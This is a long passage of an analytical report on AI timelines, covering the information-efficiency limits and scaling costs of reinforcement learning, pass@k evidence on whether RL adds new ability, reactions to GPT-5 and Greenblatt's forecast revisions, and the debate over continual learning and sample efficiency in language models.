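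In pretraining, every token teaches the model something. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, but most text is partly predictable, and Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of training. In reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, the model writes a whole attempt before it learns anything. If it succeeds with probability $s$, the result provides on average

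$$H(s) = -s\log_2 s - (1-s)\log_2(1-s)$$

bits. This reaches its maximum of one bit when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 10% it is 0.47 bits, because failure was already the likely outcome.

| Length of attempt | Success rate | Bits from the result | Bits from pretraining on as many tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 50% | 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 tokens | 10% | 0.47 | 30,000 | 64,000 |
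| 1,000,000 tokens | 50% | 1 | 3,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

Ord assumes roughly 10,000 tokens for early reasoning models and guesses a million for agents doing tasks that take a person an hour or two. The ratio worsens as tasks get longer, which is a problem if AGI requires months of independent work.

These figures are upper limits, as Ord says, and a model may learn much less from pretraining. Some bits are also far more useful than others, so whether a proof worked matters more than the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Developers can also get more information from each attempt by giving partial credit.

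DeepSeek's R1-Zero made its large gain on AIME with 5.3 million attempts, which provided at most 5.3 million bits of information, or about two-thirds of a megabyte, about which answers were right. So little information could hardly have taught the model mathematics from scratch, but it could have taught the model which of its existing habits to use.

Ord's explanation is that reinforcement learning teaches narrow skills deeply. DeepMind's Go program, for example, could beat every human at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses. Pretraining covered thousands of subjects that nobody had specifically targeted, and Ord expects fewer such untargeted gains as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. The experiment by Yin and colleagues is partial evidence against this, since training on mathematics alone raised the programming score by 24 points.

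### Ord's estimates for training and thinking time

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's published graphs to estimate the returns to reinforcement learning and longer thinking. On the graph for o1, 100 times as much thinking raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The slope for reinforcement learning is about half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so matching the gain from 100 times as much thinking would take 10,000 times as much training. The result on OpenAI's graph for o3 is roughly similar, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

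He then compared this with pretraining, where each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Earlier estimates suggest that matching one such step takes about 1,000 times as much thinking, which implies about a million times as much reinforcement learning.

The early gains from reinforcement learning required little extra compute because developers had started from almost none. If reinforcement learning grew from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute between o1 and o3, total training compute rose by only about 9%. But a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4, released in July 2025, had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. At that level, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would multiply total training compute by 5.5, and a millionfold increase would be infeasible. Ord concluded that developers may have lost the ability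 to use more compute to make models more intelligent, rather than to give them more time to think.

Ord's second calculation, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, divided one model's improvement between training and thinking time. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier Sonnet model he assumed it was built from. He drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths. The earlier model's distance below that line measured the gain from training at equal length, and the rest came from longer answers.

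| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The split is useful for working out who pays, since a developer trains a model once but someone pays for long answers every time the model is used. It's less useful for judging what reinforcement learning achieved, because the same training taught the model to make good use of answers up to 30 times as long. Without that training, extra thinking time would have helped much less. The evidence also comes from a single model from one company.

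### The replies about cost

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI agrees that extra thinking is often better value for tasks a model can already do, but disputes how long the high costs last. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. After allowing for the newer model's higher price per token, the cost had fallen about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. This is the lower end of Epoch AI's general estimate of five to tenfold. Epoch AI warns that cheap models tend to look better on benchmarks than in real work, so the true decline may be slower.

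Epoch AI also thinks there is little data behind the factor of 10,000. The o1 graph has only a few points, and OpenAI removed the numbers from its compute axis. In a separate, much smaller experiment, an improved algorithm had more than twice the slope of the one DeepSeek used. Ord's conclusion is very sensitive to the slope. If it doubled, the number of powers of ten required would halve, so 10,000 would become 100 and a million would become 1,000, which is still expensive but no longer sounds impossible.

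Ord also argued that the hourly cost of the best AI agents might be rising exponentially, which would make them less competitive with people even as they improved. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied that costs can rise because agents become more expensive relative to human labor or simply because they do larger tasks. Suppose an agent does a one-hour job for $3 when a person would charge $100, and its successor does a ten-hour job for $30 when a person would charge $1,000. The second job costs ten times as much, but both agents cost 3% as much as a person. Agents lose their cost advantage only if that percentage keeps rising. Redwood Research suspected that most of the progress in 2025 had not required such an increase.

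Data from METR, a research group that measures the time horizons of AI agents, later supported Redwood Research's suspicion. Leading models in 2026 completed tasks near their time horizon for about 3% of the human cost, and that share had not risen as the tasks got longer. Time horizons doubled about every three months even when counting only tasks that an agent finished for less than a thirty-second of the human cost. Ord had divided the budget needed for the longest tasks by a much shorter time horizon, which made the hourly cost look far too high.

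This is good evidence that progress had not depended on unsustainable spending, at least on METR's tasks. The 3% figure comes from successful attempts, and agents may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of a given length, but including failures didn't produce a rising trend either. Agents may compare less favourably with people on research than on these software tasks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes underwhelming early results from METR's cost comparison of agents and people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

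### More ability or only more reliability

A cheaper training method still wouldn't lead to AGI if it could only polish what pretraining had already produced. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, *pass@k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability $s$ each time, the chance is

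$$1-(1-s)^k$$

This can reverse a comparison. Suppose a base model solves one problem on 20% of attempts and another on 2%, and training changes these rates to 80% and 0%. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 11% to 40%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, mostly using models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Models trained with reinforcement learning scored higher with one attempt per question, but the base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the one-attempt score from 26.1% to 42.5%,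 while the score at 256 attempts steadily fell.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the 25 hardest solvable problems in one set and found sound reasoning for 24 of those problems. They also found, from the probabilities the base model assigned to the trained model's answers, that it would readily have written them, but they checked only two problems, so this is much weaker evidence than the scores. By contrast, training the small models to imitate a stronger one raised their scores at every number of attempts, so they did have room to learn more.

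They concluded that the base model limits what current reinforcement learning can achieve, but left open whether much more training would change the result. Their conclusion was close to the sceptic's claim in Patel's dialogue that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities a model already has.

### Experiments with longer or better-aimed training

One reason for the limit is inherent in the training method, under which a model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that ordinary training therefore makes no use of the problems most likely to teach a new skill.

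In an earlier experiment called ProRL, prolonged training extended what a model could solve on puzzles where its base model did poorly. Because ProRL used a large mixture of training problems, it was hard to tell where the new skill came from. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *RL Grokking Recipe* by building puzzles from an old computer game about sorting robots, in a programming language they made up, so that pretraining could not have covered them. Their starting model, which had 4 billion parameters, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each.

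Rewarding only complete solutions from the start failed, so Sun and colleagues first rewarded the share of test cases that a program passed, which led the model to produce an occasional full solution. They then switched to rewarding only full solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 updates, or some 350,000 attempts, then rose sharply to nearly 100%. Someone who stopped after 400 updates would have concluded that reinforcement learning couldn't teach the skill.

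The new skill was still fairly narrow. In a separate set of programming tasks about bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of skills they had practised, but did poorly when a problem needed an unfamiliar kind of solution. The training method that worked also relied on partial credit, which is easy to give for programs but often hard to give for other kinds of tasks.

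Other experiments also show that reinforcement learning can add ability under some conditions. *h1* (2025) trained a model on increasingly long chains of school mathematics problems, and the trained model beat its starting model even at 128 attempts per problem. A model given ordinary training on the same kind of problem did not. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the base model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups in 1,024 attempts each, but the trained model reliably solved hard problems within 16 attempts. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning added ability only when pretraining had covered little of the task and the practice problems were just beyond what the model could already do.

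That explains much of the conflict, because Yue and colleagues used standard mathematics and programming tests, which pretraining covers heavily. Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in the same trained model. In mathematics, it usually did worse than its base model when both had 1,024 attempts, but its score on a planning puzzle called BoxNet rose from 34% to 51%.

They also compared how the two models solved 240 questions. Training reduced the average number of different strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the base model's 16 attempts. The base model might have used those strategies if given more attempts. Cheng and colleagues proved that changing only how often a model uses its existing strategies can raise or lower its score at a large number of attempts, so even a gain at 1,024 attempts doesn't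 prove that the model learned a new strategy.

The approach by Cai and colleagues raised scores at 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary training lowered them by 0.5 points. But it first showed the models a few solutions from a stronger teacher. This is a promising way to train small models, but the strongest model has no stronger teacher to learn from.

For most practical purposes, the distinction between ability and reliability matters less than this dispute suggests. A model that finds a proof once in 1,000 attempts is useful only to someone who can check 1,000 proofs. Greater reliability at each step can also let a model complete longer tasks, as Todd argued about reasoning models, even if the model has learned no new kind of step.

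Larger models also provide some evidence against a fixed limit on what post-training can achieve. Several AI researchers told 80,000 Hours that older models had almost no success on software tasks longer than about ten minutes, however long they thought, while newer ones could often do tasks that take people hours. The researchers credited reinforcement learning for the improvement. Better pretraining probably helped too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning as well as the small experiments do.

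The evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore contradicts the claim that reinforcement learning can never add ability. It is still consistent with the weaker claim that short training on familiar mathematics mostly makes a model more reliable. Anyone who relied on the first claim to lower their estimate of how likely current methods are to suffice for general AI should have reversed most of that change.

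### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, when forecasters were already becoming more cautious. 80,000 Hours thinks it is clearly wrong to say that GPT-5 was a massive failure and that AI progress had more or less stopped, a story it describes as popular among journalists and academics. One of its reasons is that GPT-5 falls in the middle of the faster trend that began in 2024, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index.

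At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought that a huge increase in reinforcement learning might produce a jump in progress, perhaps to a time horizon of eight hours by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he reported that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days historically. He concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than usual but without a very large jump, and that much of the speed-up could have been a one-off gain from o3.

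GPT-5 probably didn't use a much better pretrained model, which suggested to Greenblatt that OpenAI expected weaker returns from further pretraining than from reinforcement learning. A reader replied that OpenAI might have been aiming for a model that was cheap to serve, not the most capable one it could build. That is a fair reason not to infer too much from one release, although Greenblatt's case rested on evidence from the whole year.

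### Why Greenblatt's revision was mainly about dates

Greenblatt lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from about 50% to 45%. Such AI would not necessarily meet every definition of AGI.

| When AI can fully automate AI research | Start of 2025 | After GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
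| Before 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| From 2029 to the end of 2032 | 25% | 30% |
| In 2033 or later, or never | 50% | 55% |

He took ten points from the earliest period and moved five to the next four years. The other five went to a category that covers both later success and permanent failure, and he didn't say how many belonged to each.

His reasons were almost all about how fast AI would progress. He expected time horizons to keep doubling about every 170 days, and thought AI would start to accelerate research substantially once it could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. By his figures, that was about nine doublings away, or a little over four years. Reaching that point by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days, which he thought only about 25% likely. Even then, he expected AI to need more than another year to fully automate research engineering, and a further three months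 to a year and a half to automate the rest of AI research.

He could have reached his new figure for 2033 just by expecting slower progress, without changing his estimate of the chance that current methods suffice. He gave no such breakdown, but if, for example, he put that chance at 70%, the chance of automation by 2033 if they suffice at 60%, and the chance if they don't at 27%, the overall chance of automation by 2033 would be 50%. Lowering only the 60% to 53% would reduce the overall chance to 45%.

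Some of what he saw supports current methods. He took steady progress in 2025 as evidence against the idea that AI had plateaued soon after GPT-4. He also saw a reasonable case for raising his probability for 2033, since the trend had become easier to trust, but he gave more weight to the absence of the fast progress he had considered plausible.

Greenblatt also wrote in the post that most of the futures in which AI fully automates AI research before 2028 now involved a "reasonably large trend-breaking breakthrough", as opposed to steady progress with mostly known approaches. This describes only the earliest successes, a small part of his forecast, so it doesn't show that he doubted current methods overall. For example, suppose hypothetically that he gave full automation before 2028 a 6% chance, with 4% coming from a breakthrough and 2% from known approaches. He could still put the overall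 chance that known approaches suffice at either 20% or 80%, because the figures for 2028 don't cover what those approaches could do by 2035.

An early breakthrough also doesn't show that existing methods would have failed, since they might have reached the same point several years later. On the broad reading, the breakthrough might even count as an ordinary improvement, because a better way of doing reinforcement learning could break the trend in time horizons without replacing the language model. His remark therefore implies that known methods probably won't be enough by 2028, but it leaves open whether they will be enough eventually.

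## Continual learning as the proposed missing capability

Greenblatt moved his dates because AI had progressed more slowly than he had thought possible. Two months before GPT-5 came out, Patel (2025) had lengthened his own timelines because language models don't get better at a job by doing it. Sam Altman pointed out the same limitation that August, as did Hendrycks and colleagues in October. By late 2026, agents could improve at repeated work by saving notes, but the best agent in one large test still passed fewer than half of its assignments.

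### Why a deployed model stops learning

An agent can keep what it has learned in two places: the model's weights, and whatever the surrounding software saves, such as notes. A benchmark called *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) expresses this as

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

where $\theta$ is the weights, $s$ is the saved material, $e$ is new experience and $U$ is the procedure that turns experience into changes. Developers normally fix $\theta$ when they release a model. If the software saves nothing either, tomorrow's conversation starts exactly where today's did.

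In-context learning can't easily fill this gap. The context, the text a model takes in at once, has a maximum length, and long contexts require a lot of computation because a standard transformer compares each token with every earlier one. Suppose an editor handles two interviews a week, and the drafts and comments for each come to 40,000 tokens. After six months, the total is about 2 million tokens, and a model relying on context alone would have to take in all of them for every new job.

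The obvious alternative is to keep training the weights. Researchers have known since 1989 that this can wipe out old skills, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. An invented network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how it happens. The network does task A correctly when $a + b = 2$ and task B when $a = 0$. It starts with $a = 2$ and $b = 0$, so it can do A. Training on B alone lowers $a$ to 0 and leaves $b$ unchanged, because $b$ doesn't affect B. Now $a + b = 0$, and the network can no longer do A.

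The network could have learned both skills, since $a = 0$ and $b = 2$ would have worked. Mixing examples of A into the training for B would have found that solution, but the developer would need to keep the old examples and train on them again. Other methods protect the weights that matter most to old tasks, or freeze the original network and train a small add-on. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) points out that every change to the weights also calls for new safety testing.

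### An editor's first six months

Patel had spent perhaps a hundred hours building language-model tools for his podcast. He wanted them to make automatic transcripts readable, pick out clips to post and help write essays. These are short tasks with text as both input and output, so they should suit a language model, but he rated the models 5 out of 10 at them.

A new human editor might start at the same level as a model, but Patel's editors noticed small things for themselves, thought about what he and his audience liked, and became extremely good. According to *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, "Everything that current models do, they do in their first hour on the job." After six months, a model has the same abilities it had on the first day, plus whatever its user has managed to put into its instructions.

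The models did learn during a session. After Patel rewrote a few paragraphs of an essay himself, they made good suggestions for the next ones, but they lost this understanding of his style by the next session. Summarizing the earlier context only partly solves the problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often undid improvements he had worked hard on with it because its summary left out the reasons for them. Tablan and colleagues cite a measurement in which compressing a model's context lost 60% of the facts in it.

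Patel compares writing better instructions to teaching the saxophone by having each student play until the first mistake, then sending them away and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. No beginner could play Charlie Parker from those notes, however good they became. The comparison is convincing for physical skills but less so for editing, because an editor could write down many of the lessons. A rule such as "cut false starts, but keep a pause that shows doubt" would help a new editor on the first day. How far notes can replace practice probably varies a lot from job to job.

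### Patel's dates and the first replies

Patel thought that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had told him that even then, companies could collect enough data to automate white-collar tasks within five years. Patel would take an even bet on 2028 for an AI that could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts, and on 2032 for one that could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

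He saw no obvious way to add this kind of learning to language models. But seven years is a long time in AI, and GPT-1 had only just come out seven years earlier. Unlike in 2023, he gave no probability that current methods would suffice for AGI.

An *AI 2027* co-author replied to Patel's essay, roughly agreeing with his forecast about AI doing taxes but giving a 50% chance of human-like learning by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel's estimate. The co-author expected AI to become better than people at programming around then and to speed up research so much that an advance otherwise due in 2032 would arrive within the year. Before that, developers might fine-tune a model on its recent work every week, and later every day.

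This forecast could hold even if current methods are unlikely to suffice, because the AI programmers might have to invent a new kind of learning. If daily fine-tuning were enough instead, anyone who counts it as an ordinary improvement would conclude that current methods had sufficed.

Ryan Greenblatt, who also replied, agreed with much of the essay, and his median date for dramatic change was also around 2032. But he thought other failings usually limited agents first. In software engineering, they couldn't match people given three hours to work, typically because they were bad at acting as agents or got confused. People learn something in those three hours, but six months of experience can't explain the gap. Greenblatt suspected that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would handle Patel's podcast tasks, and that nobody had yet turned this into an easy-to-use feature.

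He also disputed Patel's claim that reinforcement learning is nothing like learning at work. He argued that people mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and that AI could do the same, though it is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each attempt. He considered these differences of degree and thought AI was improving at both. He expected AI to automate AI research before it matched the best people at learning on the job.

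Greenblatt's reply is good evidence that the lack of continual learning wasn't the main obstacle for most agents in 2025, but it doesn't show that AGI is possible without continual learning. An agent that fails after an hour never runs long enough for months of experience to matter, so the lack of continual learning could become more important as agents improve.

### Altman's remark and the memory scores

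At the press briefing for GPT-5, Altman called the model "generally intelligent". But it did not keep learning from what it found after it was deployed, and he said such learning "feels like it should be part of an AGI", according to CP24's *OpenAI releases ChatGPT-5 as AI race accelerates* (2025). Semafor's *OpenAI debuts GPT-5, calling it major upgrade from previous models* reports that he still called GPT-5 a significant step towards AGI.

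*35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* says its writer had never heard Altman mention this gap before, and paraphrases him as saying that AGI will arrive when AI gets continuous learning. This paraphrase is stronger than Altman's words as quoted by CP24, which make continual learning a requirement for AGI but don't imply that it is the last one. Seven months earlier, Altman had written that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Perhaps he thought OpenAI also knew how to fill this gap, or perhaps he had begun to require more of a system before calling it AGI.

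Hendrycks and colleagues divided their 10 points for storing long-term memories into 4 for linking information and applying people's preferences, 3 for remembering the gist of stories and events, and 3 for exact recall. GPT-4 and GPT-5 earned none of the 10. In one sample question, the model must format a balance sheet to a standard that the user explained earlier in the week.

They called this kind of memory perhaps the most significant bottleneck on the way to AGI. They regarded long context as a workaround that hides the weakness and would fail on tasks needing days or weeks of accumulated experience. In their view, letting a model search stored documents is also a workaround, because it supplies facts without the memory of having done the work. As a remedy, they suggested an add-on that keeps adjusting the model's weights. They thought a full score of 100 was unlikely within a year.

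The two zeros are a little harsh, since ChatGPT already had a form of memory by the time of GPT-5. The test also measures remembering, which is easier than improving. A file of the user's preferences might be enough for a model to format the balance sheet correctly, but it wouldn't make the model a better accountant. So a later model could earn all 10 points and still fall well short of what Patel wanted from an editor.

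### The December sequel

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) turned from his own experience to what AI companies were buying. An industry had grown up to build reinforcement-learning environments, simulated tasks where models practise skills such as using Excel. He argued that this training would be pointless if models were soon to learn the way humans do, and that if they won't, AGI is not imminent.

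Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, had made a similar point. Developers were paying doctors and other experts billions of dollars to write questions and example answers. Millidge compared this to the expert systems of earlier decades, for which specialists wrote their knowledge down as rules, and slightly lengthened his timelines as a result.

Patel illustrated the problem with a biologist who had to decide whether dots on microscope slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that training a model to classify such images would be easy. Patel thought this missed the point because the biologist makes many such judgements each day, and her laboratory prepares slides in its own way. Nobody would find it worthwhile to build a separate training process for each small task.

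He considered the objection that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. He accepted this for common tools such as browsers, but said most jobs also depend on knowledge specific to one company. Others had told him that all this training would produce an automated AI researcher, which would then work out how to learn from experience. He said an AI researcher would not need to be good at PowerPoint, and he found it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people had worked on for most of a century.

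The spending is weaker evidence than Patel suggests. A company that expected human-like learners in three years could still profit until then from selling models trained to use Excel, and a company unsure of the date would want to pursue both. The spending is therefore reasonable evidence against AGI within a year or so, but weak evidence about 2030.

Comparing the two essays shows less movement than their tone might suggest.

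| Forecast | June 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI does a small business's taxes | Even odds by 2028 | No new figure |
| AI learns on the job as well as a person | Even odds by 2032 | Perhaps another 5 to 10 years |
| AGI | Yearly chance falls sharply after 2030 | Within a decade or two |

Five to 10 years from December 2025 is late 2030 to late 2035. Patel gave no probability for this range, and it includes 2032, so he may not have changed his estimate.

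He did change his description of what success would look like. In June he expected a rough early version first, then a sudden jump in AI's value once someone fully solved the problem. In December he compared continual learning to in-context learning, which GPT-3 had demonstrated in 2020 and developers were still improving. He expected a company to release something called continual learning in 2026 and competitors to copy it soon after. He also expected diminishing returns, because the millionth copy of an AI consultant would learn little that the others hadn't.

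Patel predicted that by 2030 continual learning would have progressed significantly and AI revenue would be in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but AI would not have automated all knowledge work. He would then have to name another missing capability. He defended moving the goalposts in this way, arguing that models had passed earlier tests, such as reasoning, but still could not do 95% of knowledge-work jobs, his standard for AGI.

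The comparison with in-context learning fits the broad reading quite well. In-context learning improved as developers built larger models with longer contexts, and few people would say it needed a new paradigm after GPT-3. If continual learning develops the same way, someone could accept nearly everything Patel says about its difficulty and still give current methods a high chance of eventually sufficing.

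### Byrnes's argument against learning by imitation

Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that a language model can't pick up people's ability to keep learning by training on what they write, though some people hope it will. A real continual learner, in his sense, has a rule for choosing its next action and another rule that permanently changes its weights so that later actions are better. His examples include AlphaZero and the human brain.

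An imitator trains on the behaviour of a learner that keeps changing its weights, and then the imitator's own weights stop changing. Byrnes thinks it is hopeless to expect the imitator to reproduce, through calculation alone, what the original learner did by changing its weights over perhaps millions of steps.

In the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes describes a thought experiment in which developers remove linear algebra and everything based on it from a language model's training text. They then put several linear algebra textbooks in the model's context and ask it questions that go beyond the textbooks. Byrnes predicts that the model will fail.

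His reason is that a transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and an early layer cannot use what later layers worked out about previous tokens. Understanding eigenvectors, for example, requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. The model must build this whole chain of new ideas in one pass through its layers, then rebuild it for the next token. A student who works through the same books for a month changes her brain as she goes, so a page that meant nothing to her in the first week makes sense in the fourth.

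One participant replied that reasoning models can get around the limit by writing notes to themselves. For example, a model could work out what a matrix is and write a short explanation. That text would then be available from the first layer onward, where the model could use it to understand the next idea. Byrnes answered that such notes only lengthen the textbook, and the model would still start reading them with no understanding of the subject. Another participant agreed with him that fitting so many steps of learning into a few layers would be extremely inefficient.

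The two sides were closer than this exchange suggests. The defender of notes accepted that current models would fail the test. Reinforcement learning might teach models to write better explanations for themselves, the defender thought, but it would be inefficient. The defender also doubted that automating AI research requires learning on this scale, because pretraining already covers statistics, deep learning and other fields with well-developed ideas.

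Byrnes's prediction is clear and testable, but nobody had run the experiment when he made it. His argument would matter much more for some definitions of AGI than for others. Notes might be enough for editing a podcast, which requires few concepts that a language model lacks. Devising something like general relativity, which Demis Hassabis asks of AGI, requires new concepts that build on one another.

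Byrnes warned readers not to conclude that language models can't scale to superintelligence. By his definition, a program that kept retraining a language model on new experience would be a real continual learner, because its weights would keep changing. The argument about imitation should therefore lower estimates that rely on long context and notes much more than estimates that rely on regular retraining. Byrnes separately doubts that models could invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights without outside help.

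### Agents that learn from their own notes

The clearest published results in 2026 came from agents whose weights stayed fixed. Tablan and colleagues, who make a memory system called Spark, tested it on 97 bank customer-service tasks. The agent had to find the relevant rules among about 700 policy documents while talking to a simulated customer. It tried every task four times and after each attempt wrote a rule for handling that situation. In later attempts, it could search the rules it had written.

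When an agent using the open-weight model Mistral Large was told only whether it had succeeded, its average success rate rose to 1.6 times that of an agent without notes. When it was shown the correct steps after each failure, the rate rose to 2.6 times that baseline. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, which was also shown the correct steps, improved from 24.8% to 39.7%. In earlier tests, the best models had scored only about 40% even when their instructions contained the right policy documents.

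These averages include the first attempt, when the agent had little information to use. If Sonnet did no better on its first attempt than it did without notes, its other three attempts must have averaged about 45%.

But the agent kept meeting the same 97 tasks, so some of the improvement comes from remembering answers. The result based only on success or failure is more impressive, since nobody showed the agent a solution. Remembered answers are useful for bank customers, who repeatedly ask the same things. Patel's editors, however, got better at interviews they had never heard.

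Notes also let one model use another's experience. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22 percentage points when it was given Sonnet's notes, and Sonnet's rose by 7 points with Mistral's. In June 2025, Patel had imagined one AI combining what its copies learned in every job. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* doubted that developers could merge the changed weights of copies working as an accountant and a therapist, or keep clients' secrets out of the result. Sharing notes avoids the need to merge weights, but the notes could still contain clients' secrets.

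*Continual Learning Exam* comes closer to Patel's requirement because each assignment is new. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, in fields from finance to health care. Each task is a series of five assignments for one worker. Later assignments draw on methods, files and preferences from earlier ones, and an agent must pass each one to reach the next. In October 2026, the best of 17 combinations of model and software was Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 5, which passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and all five assignments in 23.3% of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 33.2% of the assignments. Developers have released stronger models since.

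These results closely resemble those of an agent that learns nothing between assignments. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would pass 46% of all assignments and complete 24% of the tasks. But later assignments may be harder, and keeping a constant pass rate would then require some learning. The scores alone are not enough to determine whether any learning occurred. A comparison with and without notes, like the one Tablan and colleagues made, is better evidence.

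The 17 combinations improved by a median of 5.3 percentage points when they received a diagnosis of a failed submission and could try again. This mostly measures how well an agent corrects work it has just done, which is useful but different from remembering the lesson in the next job.

The same paper divides continual learning into five levels of ability. At the first level, fixed rules determine what an agent saves and reuses. At the second, the agent makes these decisions itself, as products such as OpenAI's Codex have begun to do. At the third, it can learn an unfamiliar field without people designing a new procedure. Patel's forecast for 2032 seems to require at least this third level.

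### Attempts to change the weights

All 17 combinations kept their weights fixed, although the exam also allows agents to update them. The results therefore provide no evidence about the more ambitious approaches, which try to store experience in the weights.

One of these, *test-time training*, adjusts weights or a trainable memory using the input the model is working on. It becomes continual learning only if useful changes remain for later tasks. In 2025, Google researchers proposed *nested learning*, in which some parts of a network change quickly and others slowly. The slow parts are meant to protect old knowledge while the fast ones take in new material.

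A participant in the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* described Doc-to-LoRA, which the company Sakana AI published in February 2026. Fine-tuning can store new information in a small add-on to a model's weights, but this takes a slow training run. To avoid that, Sakana trained a second network to predict the add-on almost instantly. The participant took this as a sign that language models may have no lasting disadvantage. Byrnes replied that it was a cool idea but not continual learning in his sense.

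*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning through weight changes may be closer than most people assume, if the techniques scale. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. But he thinks language models represent only about a quarter of intelligence, so a cure for forgetting would not persuade him that current methods suffice.

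Absorbing one document is a much easier test than learning from six months of work. That would involve thousands of updates, each of which could damage something the model already knew. A convincing result would show a model improving on new assignments over many such updates while keeping its old skills.

In September 2026, Patel asked three researchers in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* what technical obstacle could keep superintelligence from transforming the world by 2036. Millidge answered that continual learning might go unsolved and that skills learned in training might never transfer to real work. He thought this unlikely because reinforcement learning was already producing some of that transfer.

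The page for that episode also carries an advertisement for an AI agent that Patel's team uses. When an editor posts a rough cut of an interview, the agent matches Patel's comments to the right moments, suggests edits based on a file of his preferences and picks out possible clips. This work is close to the job he had found language models mediocre at in June 2025, though an advertisement is poor evidence of how well the agent does it. The agent relies on written notes, and Patel still employs human editors.

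## Sample efficiency, generalisation and the claim of a return to an "age of research"

An agent that kept learning on the job would still have to learn from the few examples that one job provides. If a new editor gets 100 corrections in a month and a model would need 100,000 to learn the same lessons, the model would learn too little from the job even if it could store every lesson permanently. In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever made this poor sample efficiency central to his claim that AI was returning from an age of scaling to an "age of research". Richard Sutton, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis each had a different account of what was missing. Of the four, only Hassabis gave a probability that current methods would be enough, about 50%.

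### How much text people and models learn from

A fair comparison of sample efficiency holds the level of skill fixed. If a person needs $n_p$ examples to reach that level and a model needs $n_m$, the model's handicap is

$$k = \frac{n_m}{n_p}$$

The usual illustration compares how many words a person and a model learn from. A person who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 197 million words by the age of 18 (30,000 × 365 × 18). DeepSeek-V3-Base learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words at three-quarters of a word per token, which is some 56,000 times as many. For someone who took in 100,000 words a day, the ratio would still be about 17,000.

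Neither figure is $k$, because the two learners end up with different skills. No 18-year-old can answer questions about Portuguese tax law, organic chemistry and a dozen programming languages. The model needs some of the extra text to acquire this breadth, but nobody knows how much.

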